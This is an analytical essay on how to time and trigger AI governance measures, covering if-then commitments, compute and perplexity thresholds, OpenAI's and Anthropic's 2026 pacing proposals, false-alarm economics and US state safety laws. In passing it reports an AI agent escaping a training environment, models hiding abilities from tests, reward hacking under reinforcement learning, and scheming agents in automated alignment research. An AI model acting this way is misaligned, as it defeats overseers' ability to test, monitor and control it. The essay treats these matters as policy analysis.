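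Some problems may arise before AI is able to help solve them. A politician or the head of an AI company might seize control of a country with help from AI of only intermediate ability. If that person then controlled the first superintelligence, nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because AIs can take over more easily if they're helping people who already have a good deal of power. AI might also damage public debate before anyone has AI good enough to repair it.

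Or the problem may arise late, but the best chance to solve it comes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why a window might close:

- Early agreements set precedents. Countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and the last significant treaty on outer space has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years.
- People and institutions take time to change. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and even superintelligence might not speed that up much. Presidents and chief executives usually hold office for years, so whoever is in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may well stay in charge until it is over.
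- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise to share power if it reaches superintelligence first, because a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to agree.

The power-sharing bargain is the weakest of these examples. It appeals only to governments that are unsure of winning and would rather have a safe share than gamble. A government that felt confident of winning, or wanted dominance for its own sake, would refuse. The winner would also have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such a promise credible is very hard.

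A fairly simple test follows from their argument. For each problem, a planner estimates when it will arise, when the last good chance to deal with it will pass, and when useful help from AI will be available. The problem can wait only if the help comes before both other dates. Governments may be able to move these dates. They could agree not to send probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would delay the problem of who owns other star systems until AI could advise on it. They could also bring the help forward by changing the procurement rules that keep many civil servants from using the best models.

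If progress stalls and AI never provides the hoped-for help, the loss is limited, because problems from technologies such as nanotechnology would also arrive slowly. It would be worse if AI were powerful enough to cause these problems but not good enough to solve them, because a government that had left everything to superintelligence would have nothing ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation is cheap. For example, a developer can promise to add a safeguard once a test finds a dangerous capability, and until then it pays for little more than the test.

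Help that arrives but can't be trusted is a harder problem, and AI companies already seem to be relying on that help. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that the companies fear humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust".

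*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how developers might automate alignment research. They would build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and would check that the agents aren't scheming, meaning secretly working against them. The agents would produce evidence that each new generation is safe and gradually take over more of the research. Once they were better than people at all of it, developers would put them in charge. The paper concludes that researchers following this plan could come to believe that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the agents are scheming. Alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard for people to check, so the agents could make serious mistakes without anyone noticing.

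AI is already useful for some safety research. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether language models could help to align themselves. In August, Anthropic reported that AI agents had improved a model's safety scores in tests covering ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making it less capable. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But the agents had scores to improve, and no such score exists for whether a new system is safe enough to run a laboratory's research.

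A roadmap's author can therefore leave measurable alignment work to AI with some confidence. The dependency rule applies to the rest, so people need ways to check an AI's judgement before they reach a stage that relies on it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* advises handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than they need to be to automate safety work and strategy. Each postponed problem also needs a fallback that people could carry out without AI, and that fallback takes time to prepare.

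### The political case for phasing, and the race

Even if a roadmap puts its measures in the right order, the first one may be impossible to pass. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025), a plan for protecting democracies from the effects of AI, gives four reasons why governments can't impose comprehensive rules at once. The public takes little notice of systemic risks before a crisis. Regulators don't have enough technical expertise. Companies resist rules that give them no competitive advantage. And rules lack legitimacy if governments write them before involving the people they affect.

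Sahoo and Chhawacharia would use the early phases to reduce these obstacles. For the first two years, cities test ways of overseeing political chatbots and content moderation, and the phase ends with legal rights to transparency and appeal. Between months 24 and 48, safety assessments become compulsory for automated political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters, and safety committees gain the power to shut systems down. By month 72, the rules also cover medium-risk systems, and local boards oversee those whose effects are mainly local. After that, governments keep revising the rules as they learn more.

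The pilots would train regulators and give the public some visible successes. Companies that complied early might gain customers' trust, and groups involved from the start would have a reason to defend the scheme. This is plausible, but Sahoo and Chhawacharia report no test of it. They also concede that they have few ways to make powerful AI companies comply, which is a serious gap because they count company resistance among the plan's main obstacles.

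The timetable is also slow. AI can advance faster than forecast, as GPT-6 Astra did, so a two-year pilot phase could use up all the time available. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) argues that AI advances exponentially while oversight advances linearly. By the time officials have identified a failure, developers may be several generations further on. The paper recommends gates inside companies that automatically stop a release if it fails a safety condition, whatever its commercial value. Forethought likewise expects an intelligence explosion to leave no time for "slow trial and error", which both Collingridge and the city pilots depend on.

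*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) distinguishes three delays in governing AI in robots and other machines. Governments are slow to see the disruption, slow to respond to it and slow to help the people who lose out. A timetable that begins with drafting a law omits the time governments take to notice that they need one.

Phasing makes sense only for some measures, because the four obstacles affect them unequally. A shortage of expertise is a reason to start hiring now. Low public concern can stop a ban but is much less likely to stop a budget for testing. Governments can draft unpopular laws in advance so the laws are ready if a crisis changes people's minds.

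### Working out the latest start date

A planner can estimate how long a measure can wait:

latest start date = expected trigger date − longest chain of dependent lead times − margin

The following example is illustrative, and the numbers in it are invented. On 1 December 2026, a government expects AI to reach a dangerous capability on 1 December 2029, and wants independent inspectors at work by then. It has four tasks:

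1. Pass a law that gives inspectors access to the laboratories (12 months).
2. Hire and train the inspectors, once the law has passed (8 months).
3. Develop the tests they will use, which can begin at once (14 months).
4. Hold a trial inspection, which needs both the inspectors and the tests (4 months).

Done one after another, the law, the hiring and the trial take 24 months in total. Developing the tests and holding the trial take only 18 months, so extra money for the tests wouldn't make the inspectors ready any sooner. With a margin of six months, the latest start date is 1 June 2027.

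This treats the trigger date as known. If the time to the trigger is instead exponentially distributed with a mean of 3 years, the chance of it arriving in the next month is the same however long people have waited. The probability that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is then e^(−*t*/3).

| Work begins | Inspectors ready after | Chance that they are ready in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 December 2026 | 2 years | e^(−2/3), about 51% |
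| 1 June 2027 | 2.5 years | e^(−5/6), about 43% |
| 1 December 2027 | 3 years | e^(−1), about 37% |

A government that starts on the "latest start date" will be late more often than not. A few very long waits pull up the mean, so the trigger comes before its mean date about 63 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of being ready, the government would need a lead time of less than four months. It could get close by passing the law, training the inspectors and developing the tests in advance. That would leave only the four-month trial, which it would have about an 89 percent chance of finishing in time.

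*The Last Vote* fares poorly under the same assumption. If its first phase began today, the trigger would have a 49 percent chance of arriving during the two years of pilots and a 74 percent chance by month 48.

These figures depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. If the trigger were equally likely to come at any time between two and four years from now, the mean would still be three years, but work that began today would certainly finish in time, and work that began a year later would have a 50 percent chance of doing so. The exponential model also leaves out anything people learn while they wait, although steady progress in AI would normally make the trigger look closer.

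Lead times are uncertain too, as China's unfinished AI law shows, and they can change with events. A frightening incident might speed up the inspectors' law, or lead the legislature to pass a bad one that it then has to rewrite.

The model treats readiness as all or nothing, though half-trained inspectors are probably better than none, and it leaves out the cost of building an inspectorate that turns out not to be needed. It also treats the trigger date as independent of policy, though the purpose of a slowdown is to postpone it. Finally, it assumes that people will recognise the trigger on the day it arrives. If they argue for six months about whether it has, inspectors who were ready in time will not be sent in until the argument is settled.

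## Choosing the milestones that trigger action

How long officials argue about whether a trigger has occurred depends partly on the type of event. A disaster is hard to dispute, but by then it is too late to prevent it. A laboratory test may give years of warning, though experts will disagree about what the result means. In either case, the trigger has to come early enough for the measure it sets off to be in place before the harm occurs.

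### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can observe it | How people can game it | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar date | Time since the plan began | Everyone | Officials postpone it or call a vague target met | Early or late by luck |
| Training compute | The effort that went into a model | The developer and its cloud provider | Developers split a training run, or move work to stages the rule doesn't count | Early warning at first, later too late |
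| Tested capability | What a model can do under test | The developer, and outsiders with access | Developers train on the questions, or don't try hard to bring out an ability | Late if testers miss an ability, early if it is useless outside the test |
| Incident | Harm or a near miss | The developer or the victim | Companies hide it or call it a malfunction | Late, except for near misses |
| Proven safeguard | Whether a protection works | The developer and its auditors | Developers test the safeguard against weak attacks | Early if the evidence is poor, possibly never if the standard is high |
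| Social indicator | Effects on jobs, wages or output | Statistical offices | Employers give other reasons for layoffs | Late |

Dates are the only triggers that don't depend on information from companies or victims. They work best as a backstop. For example, a legislature could order a review when a model passes a certain test or after six months, whichever comes first. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. They prefer to track several indicators in real time, since none is reliable alone.

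Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but they go out of date. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, close to the level of human experts. Many frontier models then scored in the high 80s, so the test no longer showed which was better. A safety trigger set at 80 percent would have gone off for GPT-4, which few people would now call dangerous.

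Companies can also raise a score without raising ability. Sarma and colleagues report that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the model it released. If a high score brings restrictions, a developer has an incentive to keep the score low and may not look very hard for what its model can do. Outside testers with private questions would help in both cases, but METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

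Incidents usually persuade people more than test scores do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. The company chose its own response, but a law could require developers to report such an escape within days and name the body that decides when work may resume. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, leaders often waited for an incident and then acted too late, so planners who rely on incidents should include near misses.

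Sarma and colleagues think observed market effects are a suitable trigger for workforce policy, even though job losses appear in official statistics only after employers have acted, and economists may then dispute how many of them AI caused. They want AI capabilities to guide safety and security measures, with attention to whether a new ability changes the risk, for example by giving hackers an advantage over defenders. They think investment in innovation should continue without waiting for a trigger.

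The split makes sense mainly because some harms are harder to undo than others. A government can compensate a laid-off worker a few months late, but it can't recall an engineered pathogen. Even late compensation requires a working scheme, so the government should draft the law and set up the payment system before layoffs begin.

The split is less clear for AI that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Automated AI research is a use of AI rather than a test result, but it won't show up in labour statistics until long after it matters for security, so planners should treat it as a security trigger.

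### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to a capability test. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. The usual reference is a 2024 paper by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment, although several AI companies already had such policies. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to make sure that ordinary users had no easy way to get this help.

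The "if" is a trigger, and the promise to delay is a gate. People who disagree about when the dangerous ability will arrive can agree to both, because the promise requires little until a test finds that ability.

A usable commitment has to specify:

1. the ability, in enough detail for two testers to reach the same verdict;
2. the test, and how often developers repeat it;
3. the safeguard, and how strong an attack it must withstand;
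4. the person or body that declares the result;
5. what stops if the safeguard isn't ready.

If a safeguard takes six months to build and testers wait for the dangerous ability itself to appear, the safeguard will be six months late. They need to look for a weaker ability that models tend to reach at least six months earlier. Nobody knows in advance how much time will pass between the two abilities, and the gap shrinks when progress speeds up.

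Companies have most reason to leave the fourth item vague. After spending heavily on a model, a company will be tempted to read a borderline result as a pass. A promise also binds only the company that makes it, so competitors can release models with the same ability and no safeguard. Legislators can address both problems by putting the commitment into law and having someone outside the company judge the results.

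### How compute thresholds decay

Of all the technical triggers, training compute gives a regulator the earliest warning. MIRI's proposed international agreement relies on caps of this kind. But compute measures effort, and developers keep learning to get the same result with less of it. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability after *t* years is

C(*t*) = C(0) / 3^*t*

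Aguirre would have developers start reporting at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, in three years. A developer could then build a model with that capability using less than 4 percent of the compute that triggers reporting. To keep up, a regulator would have to halve the threshold about every seven and a half months.

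The decay is visible in recent models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, often far less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered most of the Claude models released that year.

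Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued that new laws largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before answering. Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 support this account for 2025 but also show pretraining improving quickly again in 2026.

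### OpenAI's proposed limits

Alongside the data, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the leading laboratories should adopt a shared measure of progress and use it to set safety standards. Developers would promise not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims.

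Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into two principles. First, society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Second, a developer must demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. They argued that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

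The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start, because people who can't see what a model is doing will struggle to judge any other safeguard. One current method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and Pachocki wants a better method in place before developers go further. The need may already be pressing, because this method doesn't work when GPT-6 Astra solves a problem without writing out any reasoning.

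Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's 2023 proposal had a similar gap. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the new proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Downes is a little unfair, since a movable limit is still a limit if moving it takes evidence that an outsider accepts. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't appoint an outsider to judge that evidence. Until an outsider has that job, the companies would decide when to loosen the limits, under the same commercial pressure that the limits are supposed to relieve.

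### Perplexity as a yardstick

The shared measure that OpenAI proposes is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call the "closest approximation of model IQ". It shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the perplexity over *N* tokens is

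perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms add up to −4.605, so their average is −1.151, and the perplexity is e^1.151, or about 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. A better model that gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 would have a perplexity of about 2.24, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

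The exponent, 1.151 in the first case, is the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. These figures can't be perplexities, as some news reports call them, because perplexity is never lower than 1. Assuming natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge at losses below 0.8, even though the differences between models look small.

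Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the compute falls but the improvement still shows in the perplexity score. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal comment included in thezvi's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

Choosing the number is much harder. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the old rate, developers would have reached a limit set 0.1 below the best existing model in about four and a half years. At the new rate, they would reach it in less than eight months.

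The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

Even with a precise limit, people wouldn't know which abilities lie on either side of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. The scale also has no obvious human level, which is a problem for a limit defined relative to people.

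Pachocki himself named four difficulties: comparing laboratories, connecting scores to tests of practical abilities, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low the score can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry more about cheating. A developer could build an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but subtler ones probably exist, and it may be unclear whether changing the training objective counts as cheating.

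Even honest scores can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Confident mistakes raise perplexity steeply, so a model that is right more often can still score worse if it is too confident when it is wrong.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also expect an overhang. While the limit holds, companies would keep discovering better training methods that they couldn't fully use. If the limit were lifted or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. The group still supports the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and companies could amend a weak standard later. The group would prefer a rule that also slowed the search for better methods.

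A perplexity limit also becomes less effective over time, because developers can keep improving a model after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

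### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve, which starts with the first Claude model of 2023 and ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude released by then. A trigger tied to public release wouldn't yet apply to the November model.

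Each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan therefore made his main argument with OpenAI's losses, setting them beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
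| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. In Kaplan's words, loss gives a "lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

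Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for successful work. Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely on this stage more. That could make models less safe, because a model can learn to earn the reward in ways its developers never intended. Summarizing the exchange in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that companies could also use the wait to develop better training methods. That would again create an overhang.

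Kaplan's post is friendlier to OpenAI's plan than Faisal suggests in presenting all this as a rejection. Kaplan calls loss an "excellent research tool", offers to work on shared measures and treats the drawbacks of loss as problems a complete scheme would have to mitigate. Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan and Pachocki agree that developers should pace themselves, and disagree mostly about how far developers can rely on a single number to do it.

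Kaplan would use three kinds of evidence: a capability score taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade its monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results. Dario Amodei has separately proposed a waiting period before companies use their newest models for AI research.

Kaplan's list covers much more of the danger, but most of it would be harder for outsiders to check than a perplexity score on a shared set of texts. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had set out ways to track AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. It also included a plan to give outside evaluators broad access.

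METR had such access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let it publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions mean that the public has to take the central finding on trust. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. For research acceleration to trigger any action, a law will need to name someone who can see the secret evidence and has the authority to judge it.

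### False alarms and missed dangers

Regulators who use several measures must still decide how much error to accept. If any one of Kaplan's three measures is enough to stop a model, they will catch more dangerous models but also stop more safe ones. If all three must agree, they will stop fewer safe models but miss more dangerous ones.

An invented example shows how common false alarms can be. A test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, and 5 percent of all models are dangerous. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 safe ones, so about 51 percent of its 92.5 alarms are false. If only 1 percent of models were dangerous, about 85 percent of the same test's alarms would be false.

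An official might conclude that such a test is useless. Whether it is depends on what the errors cost. Let *M* be the cost of letting a dangerous model through, *F* the cost of stopping a safe one, and *p* the probability that a model is dangerous given its test result. Stopping the model is the cheaper choice if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

In the example, *p* is about 49 percent after an alarm and about 0.55 percent after a pass.

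| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Stop the model if *p* is above | After an alarm | After a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | Release | Release |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% | Stop | Release |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.1% | Stop | Stop |

The test is worth running only if a miss does between about 1.06 and 180 times as much harm as a false alarm. Below that range the regulator would release every model, and above it none. An engineered pandemic could easily do more than 180 times as much harm as a delayed product. For that danger, a pass on this test isn't enough, and the developer needs a more accurate test or a safeguard that works even if the model is dangerous.

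Regulators can also change the pass mark. If a stricter mark caught 99 percent of dangerous models but flagged 20 percent of safe ones, it would catch 4.5 more dangerous models among the same 1,000 and stop 142.5 more safe ones. The stricter mark is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 32 times as much harm as a false alarm.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the trigger sets off. If an alarm leads only to another month of testing, the regulator can set a strict mark and accept many false alarms. If it shuts down a company, the regulator needs much better evidence. A roadmap can therefore attach mild actions to early, unreliable signs and reserve severe ones until later evidence confirms the danger. In the example, requiring a second test with the same error rates to confirm the first would cut the share of alarms that are false to about 6 percent. But the two tests together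 would catch only 81 percent of dangerous models, so a developer should have to keep the model under restrictions until the second result arrives.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, apply similar reasoning to a different rule, which limits the compute companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. But they reject the safest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because its false alarms would leave companies no compute for safety research.

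These calculations assume that the error rates are known and that the two tests make mistakes independently. A model that recognises a test and hides its abilities breaks both assumptions. Both tests could miss its abilities for the same reason, and the 90 percent detection rate wouldn't apply to it because testers would have measured that rate on models that weren't hiding anything.

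## Writing the near-term rules: disclosure, testing and the power to block

A regulator can't weigh false alarms against missed dangers without seeing test results, so American legislators have mostly begun with disclosure. They are now arguing about the next two steps, independent testing and the power to stop a release. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* defends this order and adds a possible later stage in which AI resembles nuclear material more than aircraft. His company then circulated a draft bill much weaker than the essay's proposals.

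### What three states require

California passed the first of the disclosure laws, SB 53, in 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it stressed that developers would face fines for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. It added that many frontier companies already followed these practices, which made the bill easier to support but also means it changed less.

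New York's RAISE Act follows the same template and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. The legislature originally included independent audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), these were removed during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

Illinois did include audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual third-party audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

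The auditors will check whether a developer has kept its own promises, so a developer that promised little can pass easily. The fines are also small. Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.006 percent for one that earns $50 billion.

The compute threshold leaves another gap. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, so Anthropic is not required to provide model reports on them.

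### Amodei's case for starting with disclosure

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or misbehave on its own, but it didn't know what form the risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. Amodei argues that a law written then would probably have required the wrong things.

His evidence is Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. When the company set fixed requirements for future models, those that mattered very little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't covered at all. Statutes are harder to rewrite than company policies. Disclosure seemed safer because it is useful whatever form the risks take, and it produces evidence for more precise rules later.

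Amodei thinks we now have that evidence. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He therefore wants binding rules, and worries that what governments have done so far is "at least a year out of step" with AI.

The dates don't fit Amodei's argument well, because the disclosure laws hadn't had time to supply the evidence that was supposed to justify the next step. When he called for the second stage, SB 53 had been in force for about five months, and Pritzker hadn't yet signed the Illinois act. The evidence Amodei finds decisive came from Anthropic's tests of its own model, and the company had published such results for years without being legally required to.

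Some of the year's delay comes from the sequence, because a testing law takes time to prepare and put into effect. Uncertainty about the risks was a good reason to leave detailed requirements out of the statute, but a much weaker reason to put off training evaluators, hiring technical staff for an agency or giving that agency the power to write rules later, since these steps would have helped with almost any risk.

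Amodei's other defence is that disclosure, export controls on chips and data on jobs "felt like all that was possible". This is plausible, since California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill required a "kill switch", which the state's newer AI laws still lack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But this defence rests on politics rather than evidence, and Anthropic was part of the politics. Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047 and had mixed feelings about the bill.

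### Independent testing and the power to block

Amodei bases the second stage on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests, and the government could stop or reverse the release of any that failed. Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, alongside separate proposals on job losses.

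The rules would apply to a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and which either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the rules would cover many models that SB 53 does not. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year and might eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities.

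Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Every six months they would publish a report on the overall danger from their models. The report would have to cover any model they used only internally that was substantially riskier than the ones they sold, because rules triggered by a model's release would miss it.

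Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to start working with at least one independent evaluator that has no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. To discourage companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to high-stakes cases. Anthropic admits that a mature group of such evaluators doesn't exist yet, so six months looks ambitious.

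Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would have government examiners check every developer first, with private verifiers helping only once the market for them was robust enough to resist capture by the companies. Anthropic would instead start with private evaluators and build up the government's own capacity to supplement or even replace them.

Private evaluators can probably start sooner than government examiners, because governments hire slowly and some private evaluators already work with the laboratories. But companies and evaluators may become too comfortable with each other before anyone in government knows enough to object. A government could reduce this risk by hiring a few examiners at the start and having them repeat a sample of the private evaluations.

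The penalties are stiffer than in Illinois. Anthropic would outlaw false or misleading statements about safety. Fines for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue.

On blocking a model, Anthropic offers a menu of options rather than a single recommendation. An agency could act if:

1. the developer hadn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
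2. the evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough;
3. the evaluator didn't get enough time or access;
4. the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways Congress could limit the agency, which include making it go to court for every remedy, forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk, and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike, with a fast appeal for developers.

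The first three grounds are useful because an official can prove them without showing that a model is dangerous. The fourth depends heavily on the evaluator. If the agency can't rely on its own judgement and the evaluator is too lenient, nobody has grounds to stop the model.

Aircraft certification also differs in timing. The FAA must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Anthropic's framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a release, so a developer could release a model months before its review was complete. In this report's terms, the review is a trigger rather than a gate. To make it a gate, Congress would have to forbid the release until the review was complete and ensure there were enough evaluators to prevent a queue.

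### Capture and the override of state laws

When a company proposes rules for its own industry, people naturally suspect that it wants to handicap competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some social media users asked whether Anthropic's strategy would disadvantage open-source developers. The investor David Sacks has argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies more.

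The revenue and spending thresholds address much of this concern because they exempt small companies altogether, but they don't stop a large company from asking for rules that match what it already does. The removal of New York's audit requirement suggests a simpler kind of capture, in which companies get a rule dropped while few people are watching.

A larger dispute concerns preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for preemption in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He says earlier digital technologies taught the United States that different rules in different states are costly, confusing and self-defeating.

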